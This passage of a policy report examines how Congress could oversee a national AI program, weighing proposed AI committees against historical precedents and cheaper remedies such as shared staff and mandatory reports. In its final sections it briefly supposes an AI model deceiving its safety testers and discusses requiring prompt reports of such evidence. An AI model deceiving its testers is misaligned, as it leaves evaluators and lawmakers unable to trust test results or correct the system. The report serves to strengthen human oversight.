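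The AEC's dependence on the committee also helped create the close relationship that critics complained about. Congress could reduce the danger of such a relationship by having one committee oversee development and another oversee the safety unit's budget and leadership, roughly as it did with the NRC in 1977. The second committee would need the same access to test records as the first. Outside experts would also need a formal chance to question the program's engineers, with security clearances if necessary, because the most revealing evidence about emergency cooling came from cross-examination.

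## Would a select or joint committee on AI fix the problem?

Several Democratic senators called for a new congressional committee on AI in late 2026, and one of them cited the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as the model. Their proposals concerned AI in general rather than a national AI program, but a new committee could still give such a program an overseer with its own staff and a clear duty to watch it. The proposals mostly leave open whether the committee would have the powers it needs to learn of a safety failure or stop a training run.

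### The proposals

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI on September 29. He thought Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology and coordinate policy on it, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, similarly suggested a select committee in a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become Senate majority leader. He wrote that the committee should have enough "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace, and could complement the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He didn't explain whether it could report bills or issue subpoenas. He also argued that a constant spotlight on AI would help voters see Democrats as the party to trust on the subject, which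 Republicans might reasonably take as a reason not to join.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, proposed a bipartisan joint committee on AI. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports that the committee would hear from a range of experts and help develop legislation, since AI affects every standing committee in the Senate. Van Hollen also wanted the existing committees to oversee AI companies more closely and Congress to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. He did not want to wait for the joint committee before advancing bills, including one to require independent evaluations of the leading AI companies.

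In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed a joint select committee focused more narrowly on the use of AI systems to do AI research. The center describes the potential threat from automated AI research as urgent enough to need decisive action by Congress. A narrow subject would take less jurisdiction from existing committees, which might make the proposal easier to pass. It would also suit a national AI program, because a government trying to build general AI quickly would probably automate as much of the research as it could.

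Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, went furthest. In an interview reported in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026), she proposed a joint committee on AI safety modeled on the atomic energy committee and an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models. Slotkin (2026) wrote on December 7 that the committee should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry." Only the full House and Senate can pass laws, so she presumably meant the power to report bills. Her description covers oversight of the industry, so Congress would have to add federal programs explicitly if it wanted the committee to oversee them too.

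### Who objects, and why

The skeptics include Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee. A new committee with legislative authority would take subjects away from existing ones, and the Democrats about to become chairs have waited two years to run theirs. Maria Cantwell, for example, would have to share jurisdiction over AI with a new chair just as she gained the power to move her own testing plan through Commerce.

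Relying on the existing committees also has advantages. A new committee would spend its first months hiring staff and getting them security clearances, while the Armed Services and Intelligence committees already have people who can read classified test results. Most AI legislation also amends laws on other subjects, such as export controls or federal purchasing, that existing committees know well. And unless Congress took jurisdiction over AI away from the other committees, a new one would only give a national AI program another overseer.

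Schumer seems to prefer working through the existing committee chairs. Giella reports that a spokesperson told Newsweek Schumer had spent months developing an AI agenda with the incoming Democratic chairs and other senators so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. This approach would probably produce bills sooner than a new committee could. But the existing committees have held AI hearings since early 2023 without producing a major law on frontier AI, so supporters of a new committee have some reason to doubt that another agenda will be enough.

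### The December 1 vote and what followed

Schumer defeated Van Hollen, the joint committee's most prominent supporter, by 38 votes to 12 in the December 1 leadership election (Lee, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026). But the election was not really a vote on the committee. The two men agree on most issues, and Van Hollen campaigned mainly on the need for a new face, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), an Associated Press story. ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reports that Van Hollen said afterward that Democrats agreed they had to change how the Capitol does business, but his statement stops short of a promise to create a committee.

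Schumer may still find a new committee useful. MPR News reported that some Democratic senators had complained about a lack of opportunities to advance, and that some withheld their support while negotiating for committee seats. A select committee would give him a new chairmanship and perhaps a dozen prominent seats to assign.

House Democratic leaders had apparently not proposed an AI committee by early December. The task force that Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries announced on December 3 in *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House Democratic Task Force* (2026) is about corruption. House Democrats do have a party commission on AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes it as preparing policies for a Democratic majority and names Ted Lieu of California as a member. Goldstein (2026) reports in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs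 Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* that commission members received outsized financial support from the industry's political groups. A party commission can't do the work of a committee because it has no subpoena power and no Republicans. But its members would be obvious candidates for seats on an AI committee, and the same donors would then have an interest in who got those seats.

Representatives George Whitesides (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) are also starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest. It can organize briefings and build support for a bill, but it can't compel anyone to produce documents.

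Neither chamber had created an AI committee by December 7. The House could create a select committee by majority vote, most easily in the rules package it adopts on January 3. The Senate would need a resolution, and ending debate on one takes 60 votes. In his letter, Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes. Cruz's opposition therefore matters even after he loses the chair. The two chambers could create a joint committee by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto.

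### Bills and money

A committee that can report bills has leverage over officials, because it can change their program's powers, and over other members, who need its cooperation to pass their own bills. A committee that can only investigate has to persuade a standing committee to adopt its ideas.

Congress can give a temporary joint committee substantial legislative power. In August 2011 it created a joint select committee of 12 members, half from each party, to reduce the federal deficit. If a majority agreed on a bill, both chambers had to vote on it by December 23 without amendments. The members gave up in November without reaching an agreement. A joint AI committee with the same powers could bring a safety bill to a vote in both chambers even if other committees opposed it, but only if its members could settle the disputes that had divided Congress.

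Control over funding would be more useful for stopping a dangerous project, but harder to get. The senators' proposals do not clearly offer it. Even a committee with full authority over AI law would have to ask three Appropriations subcommittees for help if the program's budget were split as in the $20 billion example. Congress could reserve a few of the committee's seats for appropriators, who could then write its conditions into their own bills. They would also give the committee the budget figures for all three parts of the program.

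### Subpoenas and secrets

The House or Senate can give a select committee subpoena power in the resolution that creates it. That power would be more useful against a company than against a federal program. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, but it excludes nearly all subpoenas sent to executive branch officials in their official capacity. Under that law, a Senate select committee could sue OpenAI for its test results more easily than the Energy Secretary for test results from Oak Ridge.

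Access to classified work would be a bigger problem. A resolution governs Congress, not the executive branch, and the laws on secret programs list the committees that officials must notify, which would not include a new AI committee. If the Pentagon trained a model in a special access program, it could keep briefing Armed Services and Appropriations and tell the AI committee nothing. Congress would have to pass a law to add the committee to the lists. President Trump could veto that law, though this would be harder if it were part of the annual defense act.

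The law covering secret programs on the Energy Department's civilian side requires notice to the authorizing committees with jurisdiction. A select committee with the power to report bills on federal AI programs might qualify for that notice, while one that could only investigate probably would not.

Whistleblowers would face the same split. An evaluator at Oak Ridge could take unclassified results to the new committee, but the official channel for intelligence employees leads only to the two intelligence committees. Congress could open that channel to the AI committee with a short amendment, but the committee would need secure rooms and cleared staff before it could accept a complaint.

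### Members and terms

Party leaders could fill an AI committee with members of Armed Services, Intelligence, Science and the other committees involved. These members would know the agencies they already oversee, and their committees might see the new one as less of a threat. But they could also use their seats to protect those committees' jurisdiction, as the rival chairs on the House's temporary homeland security committee did. They would also have two committees' work to do, so staff would do much of the reading.

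Leaders could appoint to the AI committee the chairs and ranking members of the defense and intelligence committees, who already receive the most sensitive briefings. Secrecy rules might still stop them from telling the other members what they had heard.

Long service can turn overseers into promoters, as happened with atomic energy. Term limits could reduce that risk, but officials could then outlast members who have only just learned what to ask. AI changes so fast that members' technical knowledge would soon be out of date anyway. Their memory of what managers promised, such as an assurance that no model would train its successor without human review, would stay useful longer. Staggered terms of six or eight years would preserve some of that memory.

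### Closed meetings and the 2023 forums

The Senate has already tried a special process for AI. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, organized nine AI Insight Forums, where senators met technology executives, researchers and advocates behind closed doors. The forums were not committee hearings, and nobody testified under oath. They led to a policy roadmap in May 2024.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, had urged Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings instead. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the forums gave executives extraordinary access while the press and public could not check what the executives said. The Senate never released a full record. The roadmap emphasized new funding, had little on guardrails and mentioned data centers once. Bills on election deepfakes,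 high-risk AI systems and personal data then stalled despite bipartisan support.

Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed to this failure because it left the public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Both may be right, but Congress also fails to pass most technology bills that have had public hearings, so the forums are weak evidence about how secrecy affects legislation. They are better evidence that closed meetings leave little record of what was said, so a senator who joins an AI committee in 2027 can't look up what an executive promised in 2023.

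A committee overseeing a classified program would need some closed sessions. Hickok and Rotenberg point out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings although it dealt with national security. An AI committee could also hold public hearings on questions that can be answered without revealing technical secrets, such as who has the authority to stop a training run, how much the program spends on safety, and whether the testers report to the manager responsible for the deadline. It could hear about the tests themselves in closed session, keep a transcript, and publish a summary with the secrets removed.

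### Space, climate and China

Congress moved fastest after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Senate created a special committee on space on February 6, 1958, with the power to write legislation. Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, chaired it. Its members included the chairs of Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Commerce and Government Operations, who might otherwise have fought it. In less than six months, it and the House space committee, chaired by Majority Leader John McCormack, produced the law that created NASA. The Senate kept a permanent space committee until 1977, when it transferred jurisdiction over space to the Commerce Committee.

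The space committees' record on safety is less impressive. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a test of the Apollo 1 spacecraft. More than a year earlier, a NASA general had written a harsh review of the company building it. At a Senate space committee hearing in February 1967, Walter Mondale, a junior member who had heard about the review from outside NASA, asked the agency's leaders about it. They did not acknowledge that the review existed. The committee later criticized NASA for failing to tell Congress about the contractor's problems. The committee had clear jurisdiction over NASA, friendly relations with the agency and the power to change its laws, but it still needed a tip from outside the agency to learn of the review.

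The House tried a weaker kind of committee for climate change in March 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi created the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, chaired by Ed Markey of Massachusetts. It could investigate and make recommendations but could not report bills. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce and had fought to keep jurisdiction over the subject, compared such committees to "feathers on a fish."

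The climate committee held dozens of hearings, and in 2008 it voted to subpoena the Environmental Protection Agency for documents on greenhouse gases. But it couldn't produce a climate bill. House Democrats replaced Dingell with Henry Waxman as chair of Energy and Commerce in November 2008, and Waxman and Markey then wrote a bill in that committee. The bill passed the House 219 to 212 in June 2009 but did not pass the Senate. The change of chair probably did more for the bill than the select committee. Republicans let the select committee expire when they took over the House in 2011.

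The House China committee also can't report bills, but it has had more success. The House created it in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. In March 2024 its chair, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. Energy and Commerce approved the bill two days later by 50 votes to 0, and it became law in April. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, although Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it.

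The two committees had similar formal powers, so the difference in their results came from their political support. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi agreed, and Energy and Commerce wanted to act. Markey's committee faced a hostile Energy and Commerce chair and a divided House. An AI committee without legislative authority could therefore succeed on subjects where the parties and the standing committees already agree, such as keeping model weights from foreign spies. It would have much more trouble with a proposal to slow a national program for safety reasons.

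### Two commissions with the same advice

The 9/11 Commission recommended changing how Congress oversees intelligence as well as homeland security. For intelligence, it wanted either a joint committee like the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each chamber with power over both intelligence law and spending. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* reports that the commission thought the existing intelligence committees lacked "the power, influence and sustained capability" for the job. The commission also wanted smaller committees whose members could serve indefinitely.

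Congress accepted the 9/11 Commission recommendations that required the fewest members to give up power. In October 2004 the Senate removed the eight-year term limit for its Intelligence Committee, but it voted 74 to 23 against giving the committee power over spending. It agreed to create an Appropriations subcommittee on intelligence but never did. In 2007 the House created a panel with ten members from Appropriations and three from Intelligence. The panel could study the intelligence budget and make recommendations to the Defense subcommittee, which still wrote the bill. Republicans abolished the panel in 2011.

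The proposal for a joint committee made no progress. A senior Republican aide told Roll Call that it would weaken oversight and that "nobody wants to serve on a joint committee." The surviving joint committees had almost no role in legislation, so a seat on one brought little influence. This objection applies to Van Hollen's committee if it can only study AI and suggest bills, but it applies much less to a committee with the powers Slotkin wants.

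Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to plan the country's defense against cyberattacks. Unusually, its leaders, Senator Angus King of Maine and Gallagher, were sitting members who could promote its ideas from inside Congress. In March 2020 the commission recommended that each chamber create a permanent select committee on cybersecurity, with legislative authority taken from the many committees that then shared the subject.

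Within a year, Congress had put about two dozen of the commission's other recommendations into the annual defense act, including one that created a Senate-confirmed national cyber director in the White House. Neither chamber created the cybersecurity committees. Members were evidently willing to reorganize the executive branch but not to give up their own jurisdiction.

Some people would start with another commission. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls for a bipartisan group of public officials and private experts, and cites the 9/11 Commission and the commission that reviewed intelligence agencies after the Cold War. She would take some steps before the commission reports, such as placing independent reviewers inside AI companies. A commission can gather experts that Congress lacks and draft a plan not tied to either party. But the 9/11 Commission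 reported about 20 months after Congress created it. At METR's estimated rate, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow almost fiftyfold in that time. A commission also disbands after reporting, so it can't oversee a program from one training run to the next.

### Cheaper remedies

Congress could repair several of the failures without creating a committee. The table compares the options for a national AI program.

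| Remedy | Failure it could repair | Failure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Select committee that can only investigate | No committee looks at the whole program | It must persuade other committees to change the law or the budget |
| Joint committee that can report bills and has a legal right to information | Members who understand a warning can't change the program's law | Appropriators still control the money, and the committee may become a promoter |
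| Joint hearings | Officials tell different committees different things | Nobody checks the test records between hearings |
| Shared technical staff | Members can't judge a test result | Officials may withhold the result |
| One required report to all relevant committees | The committee with the right expertise never sees the result | Managers may leave out a failure, and no committee has to act |
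| Law naming one lead committee | Each committee leaves the work to the others | The lead committee may lose interest or side with the program |

Joint hearings are the easiest to arrange, because two willing chairs can schedule one. If House Science and House Intelligence questioned a program's director together, the director could not tell each committee that the subject belonged to the other. But large hearings leave little time for follow-up questions. When Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook appeared before the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees together in April 2018, 44 senators had five minutes each. A manager asked why a model had failed a safety test could easily use up five minutes without answering.

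Committees get more from working together when they share staff. In 2002 the House and Senate Intelligence committees jointly investigated the September 11 attacks. They hired a separate team of about two dozen people, who read the agencies' files and prepared nine public hearings and 13 closed sessions. The inquiry found that the CIA and the FBI had failed in important ways to share what they knew. That inquiry was temporary and began after the attacks, but Congress would need similar staff for a national AI program before an accident happened. They could work for a revived Office of Technology Assessment, as Van Hollen proposed, or for several committees under a written agreement. Either way, they would need clearances and a right to see the results of failed tests.

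A required report would do the most to keep a warning from reaching the wrong committee. By law, the Pentagon's coming report on artificial general intelligence will go only to the defense committees, though Congress could have added Science, Commerce and Intelligence with one more line. For a national program, the law could require managers to report within seven days any evidence that a model had deceived its testers. The report would go to the committees that authorize the program, the subcommittees that fund it and both intelligence committees, with secret details in a classified annex.

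In the hypothetical evaluator case, the next training run was six weeks away. A seven-day reporting deadline would leave the committees five weeks to respond, even if the evaluator never became a whistleblower. The manager who dismissed the result as a quirk might also decide it was not evidence of deception. Congress could reduce that risk by having the safety unit file the report directly, without the manager's approval, and letting shared staff inspect the original records.

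Several committees that receive the same report could still wait for one another to respond. A law naming a lead committee would at least settle who should call the first hearing, and it could require officials to brief that committee before each large training run. But the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, so either chamber could later give the work to another committee without repealing the law. Naming a lead would also restart the argument over which committee should have the role, though Congress might find it easier to choose one for a single program than for AI as a whole. For a program at Oak Ridge, the House Science Committee would be a reasonable choice, as long as the Energy and Water subcommittee received the same reports and could block funding.
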